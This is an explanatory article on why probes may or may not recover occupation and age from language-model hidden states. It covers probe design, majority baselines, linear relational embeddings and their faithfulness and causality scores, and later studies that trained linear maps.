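# Why probes can fail to recover occupation and age from language model representations

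## Probes, chance level, and four meanings of "occupation" and "age"

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from the internal activity of a larger neural network. To probe a language model for occupation, for example, they run text through the model, record the vectors of numbers it computes, and train a classifier to predict a person's occupation from those vectors. If the classifier does well on people who were not in its training data, the vectors carry information about occupation.

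A large language model can state the occupation of many famous people when asked, so the information must be somewhere in the network. Yet a probe for occupation or age may score no better than guessing. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) documents this mismatch for company chief executives. The language model GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested could reproduce the model's answers from its internal vector for the company more than 6 percent of the time.

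A probe can score low because the labels are bad, the model has gaps in what it learned, the probe reads the wrong place in the network, or the information is encoded in a way the probe cannot decode. Telling these causes apart requires clear definitions of "probe," "chance level," "occupation," and "age."

### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Both steps add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. If h(ℓ) stands for one token's vector after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling:

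a = h(ℓ−1) + attention output

h(ℓ) = a + feed-forward(a)

The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at that layer. The words "activation" and "representation" usually mean the same thing. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) examined Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 400 hidden states, or about two million numbers, and a probe normally reads one of those 400 hidden states.

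In GPT-type models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the hidden state at "Davis" therefore contains no information from the words that follow. It can contain what the model has stored about Miles Davis, because the early layers add this information. Hernandez and colleagues call this enrichment. In their account, by about halfway through the layers, the hidden state holds the information needed to complete a sentence about his instrument or birthplace.

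They therefore read the hidden state at the last token of the subject. The subject is the person or thing a fact is about. Here it is Miles Davis, the relation is playing an instrument, and the object is the trumpet. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reads the same token at every layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) instead uses the last token of the sentence, with hidden states from either one layer or all layers joined end to end.

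### How researchers train and test a probe

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers collect pairs (h, y), where h is a hidden state and y is its label, such as "physicist". They set aside some of the pairs, often a fifth, for testing and train the probe on the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues also keep all pairs about the same subject in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe trained on five sentences about Marie Curie can label a sixth by detecting features specific to her, without having learned anything about how the model encodes physicists in general.

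A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row per occupation. Each row multiplies the coordinates of h by its own weights and sums them, b adds a constant, and the result is a score for that occupation. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which turns them into probabilities, and the probe's answer is the occupation with the largest one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

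L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trains its linear probes with this loss, though without the constant b.

With ten occupations and 5,120 coordinates, W has 51,200 weights. If the training set contains fewer people than h has coordinates, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they have been randomly shuffled. Training accuracy is therefore almost useless as evidence, and the probe must be judged on held-out accuracy. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* takes the common approach of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss and tuning the size of the penalty on a separate development set.

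A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one hidden layer, known as an MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron):

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

Here W₁ computes a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and W₂ turns the results into scores. ReLU lets the boundary between two occupations bend, so the probe can separate regions that no flat boundary could. Without it, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Emergent World Representations*, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses a version with added constants and 50 hidden units. For a 5,120-number hidden state, 50 units mean 256,000 weights in W₁.

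An MLP probe can represent more than a linear probe, but this flexibility also means it may learn the task by itself from the training data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this objection to Hewitt and Liang (2019), who proposed giving the probe a control task with arbitrary labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared both kinds of probe on the dictionary form of a word and on its inflection. In English, the MLP probes were mostly no more selective than the linear ones, and often less so; Turkish was the main exception. These results concern properties of words, and results for a person's job could differ, but there is no general reason to expect an MLP probe to succeed where a linear one fails.

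If the label is a number, such as an age in years, the probe is a regression instead of a classifier. It outputs w·h + b, and the baseline is the error from guessing the average age for everyone.

### Chance level and the majority baseline

Chance level is the score of a guess that ignores the hidden state. Suppose a test set holds 100 people: 55 athletes, 20 politicians, 15 musicians and 10 actors. Picking one of the four occupations at random is right 25 percent of the time. Answering "athlete" for everyone is right 55 percent of the time. This second figure, the majority baseline, is the one to compare a probe against when classes are unequal. A probe with 54 percent accuracy is right more than twice as often as a random pick, but it falls below the majority baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the hidden state encodes occupation. Even 58 percent would be weak evidence, because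 with 100 test people the sampling error is around five percentage points.

Always guessing the most common answer can succeed far more often than guessing at random. Ravfogel and colleagues' probe has to pick the first token of the correct answer from the model's whole vocabulary, where a random pick is right about once in 100,000 tries. On T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, always giving the most common answer is right 14 to 18 percent of the time. A probe that scored 15 percent there would be right 15,000 times as often as a random pick, but it might have learned only which answer is most common.

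It's easy to make the same mistake with yes-or-no probes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trains 100 probes, each to detect whether a particular object is in a given box. In one of its examples, two objects are present and 98 are absent, so answering "not present" for every object would be 98 percent correct. The paper scores only the objects mentioned in the text, and it cautions that even this score can be too high if the probes always answer "not present".

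Beating the majority baseline does not show that a model has learned the probed property either, because a network with random, untrained weights still preserves some information about its input, which a probe can pick up. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed it for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is right about 53 percent of the time. Linear probes reached almost 80 percent on the trained model, but they also reached 73 percent on a random network. MLP probes showed a much larger gap, with about 98 percent on the trained model and 75 percent on the random one.

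Another check is to shuffle the labels. Lee and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings paired with their true gender, age and occupation attributes to the same embeddings paired with attributes at random, and found more linear structure in the true pairing.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect a linear probe to succeed is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks encode features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025 and found that its meaning varied among them.

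Applied to a single attribute, the hypothesis has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the attribute is linearly decodable, so that some linear probe recovers it on examples outside its training set. The strong form adds that the model uses this encoding when it computes its output. Lee and colleagues call the two claims representation formation and representation use, and insist that anyone who makes either claim should name the model, the location in it, the attribute and the population of inputs. Once these are fixed, the weak form says that there exist a W and a b for which

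E[loss(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

The left side is the average loss over the population, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. When each of a classifier's predictions is scored as right or wrong, the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy.

A claim of linear decodability is meaningful only if the tolerance ε is well below the error of the majority baseline. In the example with 55 athletes, a probe with every weight in W set to zero and a bias b that favours "athlete" has a loss of 0.45. If ε were 0.45 or more, occupation would count as linearly represented in every model, including those with random weights.

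To test the strong form, a researcher must alter the hidden state along the supposed direction and check whether the output changes to match. Hernandez and colleagues did this with linear relational embeddings, which are linear maps extracted from the model. After they edited the hidden state for Miles Davis, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". High probe accuracy doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because a model can carry information that its later layers don't use.

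A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Even if the weak form is true and a suitable W and b exist, training often uses only a few hundred examples and may not find them. A model may also represent an attribute in a shape that no linear probe can read, as with days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

Whether a probe succeeds can also depend on how the attribute is defined. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones in Othello models reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The early conclusion that the board had no simple linear encoding resulted from the choice of labels.

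"Weak" and "strong" also have a different meaning in this literature, which goes back to Smith (2024). In that sense, the weak hypothesis is that some features are linear directions, and the strong hypothesis is that all of them are. The circular representation of the days of the week refutes the strong hypothesis, but it isn't evidence about whether a model encodes a person's occupation as a direction.

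### Four targets behind two words

"Probing for occupation" can mean at least four different experiments, and the same goes for age. They differ in where the answer comes from.

One target is a stored fact about a known person. The prompt contains a name, and the model must supply the job from what it learned in training. The "person occupation" relation in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues is an example. It has 821 pairs, each matching a person to a job, and uses prompts such as "[name] works professionally as a". GPT-J got about 131 of these right, averaged over repeated trials. For the rest, the model may never have learned the job, which would leave a probe nothing to recover. Age fits this target awkwardly because it changes every year. Birth year is stable, and the dataset has a separate relation for the birth years of presidents.

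The same dataset contains a relation called "occupation age", which pairs jobs with the ages people associate with them. Hernandez and colleagues class it as an implicit bias, alongside relations such as "occupation gender". GPT-J matched the labels on about 26 of the relation's 45 examples. The labels record stereotypes about jobs, not facts about individuals such as their birth years, so a high or low score is no evidence about whether a model has information about any person's age.

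A probe might instead predict the occupation or age of the user, or of a text's author. For example, when someone writes to a chatbot about swapping night shifts on a hospital ward, the probe might predict from the hidden states whether the writer is a nurse or is over forty. The label is the writer's real job or age, which the researcher has to learn from another source. The model has no stored information about this stranger, so the prediction depends on clues in the message. If there are none, no probe can beat the baseline, however good the model is.

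Finally, the prompt may state the trait. Feng and colleagues build passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food, using sentences such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." To find the occupations, a linear probe reads the hidden state at each token, at layer 20 of 40, and outputs either an occupation or "none". The harder part is binding, which means working out who has which job. Feng and colleagues do this by measuring how similar the hidden states of names and occupations are within a particular subspace, then assigning each occupation to the closest name. A method that found both jobs but guessed who held them would pair them correctly half the time. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related structure, a low-dimensional linear subspace that encodes which entity and which relation an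 attribute belongs to.

Results for one of these targets do not carry over to another. When the prompt contains the word "nurse", a probe can succeed even if the model has no stored information about Greg. That success gives no reason to expect a probe to recover a minor politician's job from the last token of his name. Similarly, a failure to guess strangers' ages from their messages would not be evidence against a linear encoding of presidents' birth years. In Lee and colleagues' terms, both the attribute and the population of inputs have changed, so the hypothesis being tested has changed too.

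## Linear relational embeddings and their scores for occupation and age

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues ran experiments on 47 relations, including a person's occupation, and several later studies of how language models store facts build on them. Their method, the linear relational embedding (LRE), uses a linear map plus a constant to imitate the steps that take the model from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They calculate the LRE from the model's derivatives rather than training it like a probe. The name goes back to Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed representing relations between concepts as linear maps in the early 2000s.

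Whether a poor LRE score on a relation means that a linear probe would also fail depends on how the LRE is computed.

### From the model's calculation to a linear map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at "Davis" after one of the earlier or middle layers, and let o be the last layer's hidden state at "the", from which the model predicts the next token. Everything the model does between these two points is a function of s and of the surrounding text c:

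o = F(s, c)

F includes all the remaining layers, so it is far from linear. But a smooth function looks almost straight close to any one point. If s₀ is the hidden state for another musician, then for hidden states near s₀:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives at s₀. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of o changes when coordinate j of s changes. Multiplying out the bracket gives a linear map plus a constant:

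F(s, c) ≈ Js + [F(s₀, c) − Js₀]

An approximation around a single musician would inherit that musician's peculiarities. Hernandez and colleagues therefore take eight subjects of the same relation, calculate both parts for each, and average them:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

While they calculate the derivatives for one of the eight examples, they put the other seven in the prompt as worked examples, which makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with some other word. When they average, they assume that any departures of F from a straight line for individual subjects cancel out over many subjects.

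The last ingredient is a scaling factor, β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

β is there because W turns out to be too flat. Transformers rescale hidden states to a standard size before using them, so the derivative can give the right direction of change but the wrong amount. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by moving from one subject's hidden state to another's and comparing the real change in o with the change that W predicts. The real change was about 2.5 times larger for athletes and their sports, and about 4.2 times larger for countries and their capitals. They set β to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

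Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain what goes wrong without β. They write the LRE in a slightly different form, which applies β inside the constant as well:

LRE(s) = mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The first term is the model's average output for the eight reference subjects, so only the second term depends on s. When β is too small, the first term dominates and the LRE returns nearly the same answer for every subject. For occupation, it might return "actor" for every name.

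### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top token. The LRE's output goes through the model's own decoder, which converts a final hidden state into scores for the whole vocabulary, so a matching answer such as "trumpet" has to outscore tens of thousands of other tokens. Hernandez and colleagues test only subjects for which GPT-J's answer is correct. Their occupation score therefore comes from roughly 131 people, and gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain a low score.

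Faithfulness and causality both score only the first token of the answer. This makes little difference for occupation, because all 31 jobs in the dataset begin with different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. By contrast, the names of the 287 chief executives begin with only 208 different tokens.

An LRE can score above zero on faithfulness even if it gives the same answer for every subject. When β is 0, the subject drops out of the formula and the LRE always gives b. Averaged over relations, this still matched GPT-J's answer 17 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent at β = 1 and 59 percent at β = 2.25. Rohweder and colleagues ran a similar check on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. Using only the constant part of the LRE, they got the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes, the right playing position for 7 of 24, and the right capital for none of 22 countries. With the subject included, the counts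 rose to 22 for sport, 19 for position and 12 for capital.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns of the same inflation in scores when the model and the map both default to one token for a relation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) prefers causality as a measure for this reason.

The causality test runs the LRE backwards, and it is how Hernandez and colleagues got GPT-J to replace Miles Davis's trumpet with a guitar. They take o′, the final hidden state the model produces for a guitarist, and calculate how s would have to change to produce it:

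Δs = W†(o′ − o)

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions (131 for occupation), because a full inverse would amplify the noise in the weak ones. They add Δs to the hidden state at "Davis", run the rest of the model, and count a success if "guitar" becomes the top token. For comparison, they also replace the hidden state at "Davis" with the guitarist's whole hidden state, which gives an upper limit on what an edit at that point can achieve.

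If W contained no information about instruments, Δs would be more or less arbitrary, and the edit would rarely produce the intended instrument. It is therefore much harder to inflate causality than faithfulness by always giving the same answer.

### The scores for occupation

The LRE reached more than 60 percent faithfulness on almost half of the 47 relations. For capital cities, faithfulness was between 0.84 and 0.87 across four wordings of the prompt. For occupation, Hernandez and colleagues tried three wordings, "works professionally as a", "works as a" and "By profession, … is a". Faithfulness was 0.41, 0.44 and 0.46, and causality was 0.55, 0.58 and 0.58. In their full list of relations, occupation has a faithfulness of 0.49 and a causality of 0.66. Scores varied by around 0.1 between trials with different sets of eight examples, so the differences in faithfulness among the occupation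 results are small by comparison.

The table compares these results with those for some other relations. The GPT-J figures come from Hernandez and colleagues, and the OLMo figures from Rohweder and colleagues, who left out relations whose subjects are jobs.

| Relation | Different answers | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job → gender people associate with it | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | – |
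| Country → capital city | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Job → age people associate with it | 2 | 0.68 | 1.00 | – |
| President → birth year | 15 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Person → occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

A faithfulness of 0.4 for occupation is mediocre compared with the score for capital cities, but it is well above the roughly 3 percent accuracy of picking one of 31 jobs at random. Always guessing the most common job, the majority baseline, is a stricter comparison. Hernandez and colleagues draw a random-guess line for each relation in a chart but print no values, so the exact margin over the majority baseline is unclear. The causality score makes it unlikely that the LRE was just repeating one popular job, because more than half of the edits switched GPT-J's answer to the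 job the researchers had chosen.

OLMo's score of 0.71 is higher than GPT-J's 0.41, but part of the difference may come from how OLMo was tested. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and chose the best using the same people for whom they reported the score. They also kept people whose job OLMo gets wrong. If OLMo gives the same common job for many unfamiliar names, an LRE can match those answers without using any information about the person. Still, the two results together are a reason not to treat 0.41 as a fixed property of occupation, since the score depends on the model, the settings and the people in the test.

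### The scores for age

The LRE's faithfulness in GPT-J is 0.68 on "occupation age", the relation about job stereotypes. There are only two possible answers, so an LRE that gave the same answer for every job would also score 0.68 if that answer were correct for 68 percent of the jobs in the test. The random-guess baseline for this small relation is again shown only as a mark on a chart, without a number. The score is therefore weak evidence that the LRE can tell "young" jobs from "old" ones.

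The causality score for the same relation is 1.00, with no variation across 24 trials. Every edit switched the answer from one age group to the other. So a direction in the hidden state controls which age GPT-J associates with a job. But the unedited hidden states of different jobs may not be well separated along this direction, and a probe would need them to be. The relation between jobs and gender also has jobs as subjects and only two answers. Its faithfulness is 0.98, which suggests that the weaker result for age isn't simply due to having jobs as subjects.

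Presidents' birth years come closer to a fact about a person's age. The GPT-J faithfulness of 0.54 is based on few examples, since the relation contains 19 presidents and Hernandez and colleagues used eight for the estimate, leaving 11 for testing. The first-token rule also works poorly for years. GPT-J's vocabulary gives the 15 birth years only nine different first tokens, and LLaMA-13B splits numbers into digits, so every birth year in the set begins with "1". Hernandez and colleagues left birth years out for LLaMA-13B because an LRE would have been right every time without using any information about the president.

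Rohweder and colleagues first got a perfect faithfulness score of 1.000 for birth years. OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a number, so the LRE and the model had both predicted a space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the score fell to 0.74. The corrected score still only measures whether the LRE gets the decade right, because the first token of "1743" is "174".

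### Company chief executives

The company relation, on which no linear method passed 6 percent, is the clearest failure in the dataset. Hernandez and colleagues varied the LRE's layer and its eight examples, and neither helped. They also tried other linear methods:

- decoding the subject's hidden state directly, with no map at all;
- adding a constant vector to the hidden state and decoding the result;
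- fitting a linear regression from s to o on eight examples;
- applying the LRE to the subject's input embedding, before any layer has processed it.

They infer from these failures that GPT-J uses a more complicated, nonlinear process to find chief executives. They notice that the relations with the worst scores tend to be those whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that such a large set of answers may not fit into a linear encoding at a single layer.

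Their evidence is narrower than the phrase "no linear method" suggests. The regression is the only alternative that learns a full linear map from data, and it had eight examples from which to determine thousands of weights for each output coordinate. Faithfulness of 6 percent also doesn't rule out linear structure, since 31 percent of the causality edits on this relation succeeded. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, mention the possibility that the model's attention step may fetch some facts later and write them straight to the position where the answer appears. Such facts would be missing from the subject's hidden state, so nonlinear probes wouldn't find them there either.

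A trained classifier also has trouble with chief executives because it needs training examples for every class it predicts, and the dataset's 298 companies have 287 different chief executives. Almost every company in the test set would have an answer that the classifier had never seen. Occupation doesn't have this problem, because its 821 people share 31 jobs, about 26 people per job on average.

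### Why faithfulness drops in later layers

For most relations, faithfulness rises through the early layers while the model adds stored facts to the subject's hidden state, then falls. For athletes and their sports, GPT-J's hidden states support a good LRE from layer 7 to layer 17, and faithfulness drops sharply after that.

Hernandez and colleagues propose that faithfulness drops in later layers because the hidden state shifts from encoding facts about the subject to predicting the next token. In the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", later layers at the name have to predict "plays" and may no longer retain facts about Messi. To test this, they removed the connecting words, so that the prompt was a list of names each followed directly by a sport. The next token after "Messi" was now the answer itself, and faithfulness kept improving in later layers, as their explanation predicts.

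Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer by its causality score, which gave layer 8 for occupation. The best layer for editing may not be the best for reading. An edit in a late layer leaves the original person's hidden states in earlier layers, where attention can still use them and counteract the edit. In Llama2-7b, Chanin and colleagues found that edits worked best in early layers, while classification accuracy kept rising up to layer 19. The published faithfulness for occupation may therefore be lower than the LRE could have achieved at another layer.

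### A low LRE score and a successful probe

A linear probe can succeed where an LRE fails, because the probe only has to separate the classes, while the LRE has to approximate the model's calculation. Suppose one coordinate x of the hidden state is +1 for musicians and −1 for everyone else, and the model's output depends on tanh(3x). The output changes by 1.99 between a non-musician and a musician, with most of the change near x = 0. But the LRE uses slopes measured at real people, where x is +1 or −1 and the slope is only about 0.03. It therefore predicts a change of 0.06, or 0.13 with β at 2.25, and would give nearly the same output for everyone. A linear probe that checks whether x is positive would classify everyone correctly.

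A faithful LRE is nearly a linear classifier whose classes are tokens. If it reproduces the model's answers for new people, then a linear map can recover those answers.

Rohweder and colleagues give an example of an LRE missing facts that the model gets right. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo correctly answers questions about both cities. The LRE reproduced only 12 of the 22 capitals. Among its errors, it gave the country's name instead of the capital for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and it gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco. Most of the misses were countries missing from the original dataset, so the 0.88 score for capitals partly reflects which countries that dataset included.

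### Inverted LREs and support vector machines

Chanin and colleagues turned the LRE into a classifier and compared it with a trained one on the same dataset. For each possible answer, such as "nurse", they take the hidden states the model produces for that answer, send them backwards through the LRE, and average the results:

v = mean of W†(o − b)

After scaling, v is a direction of length 1 in the space of subject hidden states. To classify a new person, the method takes the dot product of the person's hidden state with the direction for each job and chooses the job with the largest result. The LRE calculation was also changed to use all the tokens of the answer instead of only the first, and to stop at a layer before the last. The trained classifier used for comparison was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes.

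The inverted LRE's average accuracy across relations was 81 percent on both GPT-J and Llama2-7b, compared with 75 and 73 percent for the SVM. Edits with the inverted LRE's directions also changed the models' answers more reliably than edits with the SVM's, succeeding 84 percent of the time versus 76 percent on GPT-J, and 78 percent versus 69 percent on Llama2-7b.

The inverted LRE's accuracy advantage over the SVM is well supported only for Llama2-7b, where it was statistically significant in all five random splits of the data. On GPT-J, when Chanin and colleagues weighted every test example equally instead of averaging over relations, the inverted LRE was significantly better in one split, the SVM was significantly better in another, and the remaining three showed no significant difference. Their bar charts for individual relations, which do not print exact values, show the inverted LRE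 beating the SVM on most relations but not all.

These accuracies are much higher than the average faithfulness of 59 percent that Hernandez and colleagues obtained on GPT-J, but the two numbers measure different tasks. Chanin and colleagues' classifiers select from the known answers to a relation, while the original LRE selects from the whole vocabulary. Chanin and colleagues also dropped relations in which every subject has its own answer, because no test answer would have appeared in training. The comparison does show that derivatives from a small number of examples (20 in the main experiment) can yield good classifiers. Much of the original LRE's difficulty comes from having to reproduce the model's final output.

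The choice of examples also affects accuracy. When Chanin and colleagues calculated the LRE from only one example, accuracy was 69 percent if the example's answer differed from the class they wanted to detect, and 31 percent if it matched. They say they don't yet understand why.

### Probes trained on the model's own answers

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, replace the derivatives with training. They build on a definition from *All or None* (2024), which asks whether a linear map can predict how a model would answer a question about a text, given only the hidden state for the text without the question. For verb tense, they first ask the model about the tense of a sentence and record p, the probabilities it gives to "past", "present" and "future". They then run the sentence without the question and train a linear probe on its hidden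 state to give its own probabilities, q, for the same three words. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over sentences:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero when the probe reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

This probe was compared with an LRE and with a control probe trained on shuffled hidden states. For tense in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, the trained probe agreed with the model's answers at an F1 score of 0.95, while the LRE reached 0.48 and the control 0.30. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.) Tense was therefore encoded almost perfectly linearly, despite the low LRE score. However, the LRE did slightly better than the trained probe on whether a statement is true, scoring 0.92 to the probe's 0.90.

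Valer and colleagues did not test occupation or age, and their comparison was uneven. The trained probe learned from about 8,000 sentences for tense, while the LRE used five examples and a different prompt. In two of the eight combinations of model and task, the LRE mostly repeated a few tokens, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" when the question was about the language of a sentence. They suspect the prompt caused this, and they also found the LRE very sensitive to β and the other settings. The KL divergence itself probably doesn't explain the difference between the probe and the LRE. On Llama-3.1, an ordinary SVM trained on the model's top answers predicted them almost as well as the probe did, with an F1 of 0.94 on tense against the probe's 0.95.

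Training a probe on the model's answers instead of the true labels can also help separate the model's errors from the probe's. When Valer and colleagues had Llama-3.1 classify sentences as fact or opinion, both the model and the probe scored 0.63 against the human labels, just below the majority baseline of 0.64. Against Llama's own answers, the probe scored 0.88, compared with 0.47 for the control. Llama's answers were linearly readable but often wrong. Similarly, if a model represents an obscure actor as a lawyer, a probe could read "lawyer" correctly and still be marked wrong.

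A probe's agreement with the model is informative only when the model's answers vary. On the fact-or-opinion question, Gemma-2 gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, and a probe can match such answers with all its weights at zero.

For facts about named people, Ravfogel and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2023 experiments, that the Jacobian came from only a few examples. They trained linear maps on more examples of each relation, to predict the embedding of the answer instead of the hidden state that precedes it. With these maps they found a linearly decodable signal in the subject's hidden state in all five models they tested, and occupation was one of their relations.

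## Studies in which probes do recover occupation and age

A linear probe can recover facts about a well-known person, including occupation and century of birth, from the hidden state at the person's name. The main evidence comes from the trained linear maps of Ravfogel and colleagues. Other researchers have had similar success with traits of users and authors. If one linear probe recovers occupation from Llama-3.1-8B, then the model encodes occupation linearly, even if another probe scores at chance. The second probe may have had worse training data or read a different token.

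Successful probe results also need checking, because a probe can score well by picking up clues that don't depend on the language model. For example, the name "Maria" is itself a clue to gender.

### Facts about well-known people

Ravfogel and colleagues prompted Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a list of people. They asked it to prefer widely documented people and to skip anyone with even one uncertain attribute. The final set has 866 people and seven relations: occupation, century of birth, city of birth, country of birth, gender, religion and main language. The prompt also asked for the names of fathers, mothers and spouses, but the final set doesn't include these relations, so the results for people leave out the kind of relation on which the LRE did worst.

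For each relation and each layer, the probe computes

prediction = ABs + b

where s is the hidden state at the last token of the name. The matrix B squeezes s down to 512 numbers, and A expands them back to full size. The target is d, the vector for the first token of the correct answer in the model's output matrix. (A language model scores a candidate token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with that token's vector.) Training minimises

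L = 1 − cos(ABs + b, d)

which is zero when the prediction points in exactly the same direction as d. The length of the prediction doesn't matter. Ravfogel and colleagues chose this loss because the usual squared error had made the predictions collapse in size.

To score the probe, they rank every token in the vocabulary by how similar its vector is to the probe's prediction. Hits@1 is the share of test people for whom the correct token ranks first.

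On Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, A and B together contain about 4.2 million weights, while the training set contains only about 690 people. The test set is the remaining fifth, about 170 people, so the sampling error on a score of 0.6 is around four percentage points.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran the experiment on five open models, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters. Across all the relations for people, Hits@1 at each model's best layer was between 0.58 and 0.66. They report that the scores for individual relations are well above the majority baseline.

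They chart occupation's score and its baseline without printing either number, and they describe occupation as one of the harder relations for people. Occupation's score may therefore be well below the average of 0.58 to 0.66. Gender probably raises the average, since it has few possible answers and a first name often reveals it.

Century of birth is the closest of the seven relations to age, but it is a coarse target. Isaac Newton and Johann Sebastian Bach were born about four decades apart in the same century. As with presidents' birth years, scoring only the first token could make the task even easier if "18th century" and "19th century" both begin with the token "1".

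The new probes found a linear encoding of the output vectors that an earlier method had missed. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, the 2023 experiments of Hernandez and colleagues had found no such encoding in the subject's hidden state. The new probes had hundreds of training examples and also used a different loss, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

Because Claude compiled both the list of people and their labels, the results might reflect its particular choices. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on T-REx, using only facts for which the correct first token was among the model's three most likely predictions. For three of the five models, Hits@1 over all relations was 0.53 to 0.55, or three to four times the majority baseline. Scores peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers and dipped slightly at the end.

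These findings fit Ravfogel and colleagues' theory that a subject's vector is a sum of components, one for each relation. However, their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. They did change answers by editing vectors, but they ran that experiment only on small models they had trained on artificial facts. For occupation in Llama or Qwen, their probes support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but don't test the strong form.

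### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A probe can score well without reading anything the model has stored about a person, either by memorising its training examples or by using clues in the text. Different checks detect these two problems.

Hewitt and Liang's control task checks for memorising. They worked with properties of words, such as part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "bank" might be class 7 in every sentence. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

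Suppose a large probe gets 97 percent on real parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels, while a small probe gets 95 and 70. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the large probe and 25 for the small one. The small probe is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is better evidence about the hidden states because it is much worse at memorising.

An equivalent control task for occupation would assign each person a random job. With a subject-disjoint split, the training set contains no information about a new person's random job, so the control score falls to roughly the majority baseline, and selectivity is the probe's margin over that baseline. The split used by Ravfogel and colleagues therefore already serves most of the purpose of a control task.

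A subject-disjoint split does not remove clues in the text, because the same clues also work for new people. A probe that links the ending "-ova" with Slavic languages will be right about many women who were not in its training data. Random labels don't expose this either, since the link is real. A text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the text without hidden states, can check for such clues. For names, it might count short sequences of letters. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the language model has stored anything about these people.

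Ravfogel and colleagues provide a partial substitute by also probing layer 0, before any layer has processed the input. There, the hidden state at "Davis" is just the model's vector for that token. They score each test person 1 if the correct token ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and report the average, called mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For people, MRR was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer.

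Some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.69 may come from the rest of the name rather than from stored facts. The hidden state at "Davis" has no information about "Miles" until attention brings it in, so only probes on later layers can use the full name. A text-only classifier would have the full name and would probably beat the layer-0 probe, at least on gender.

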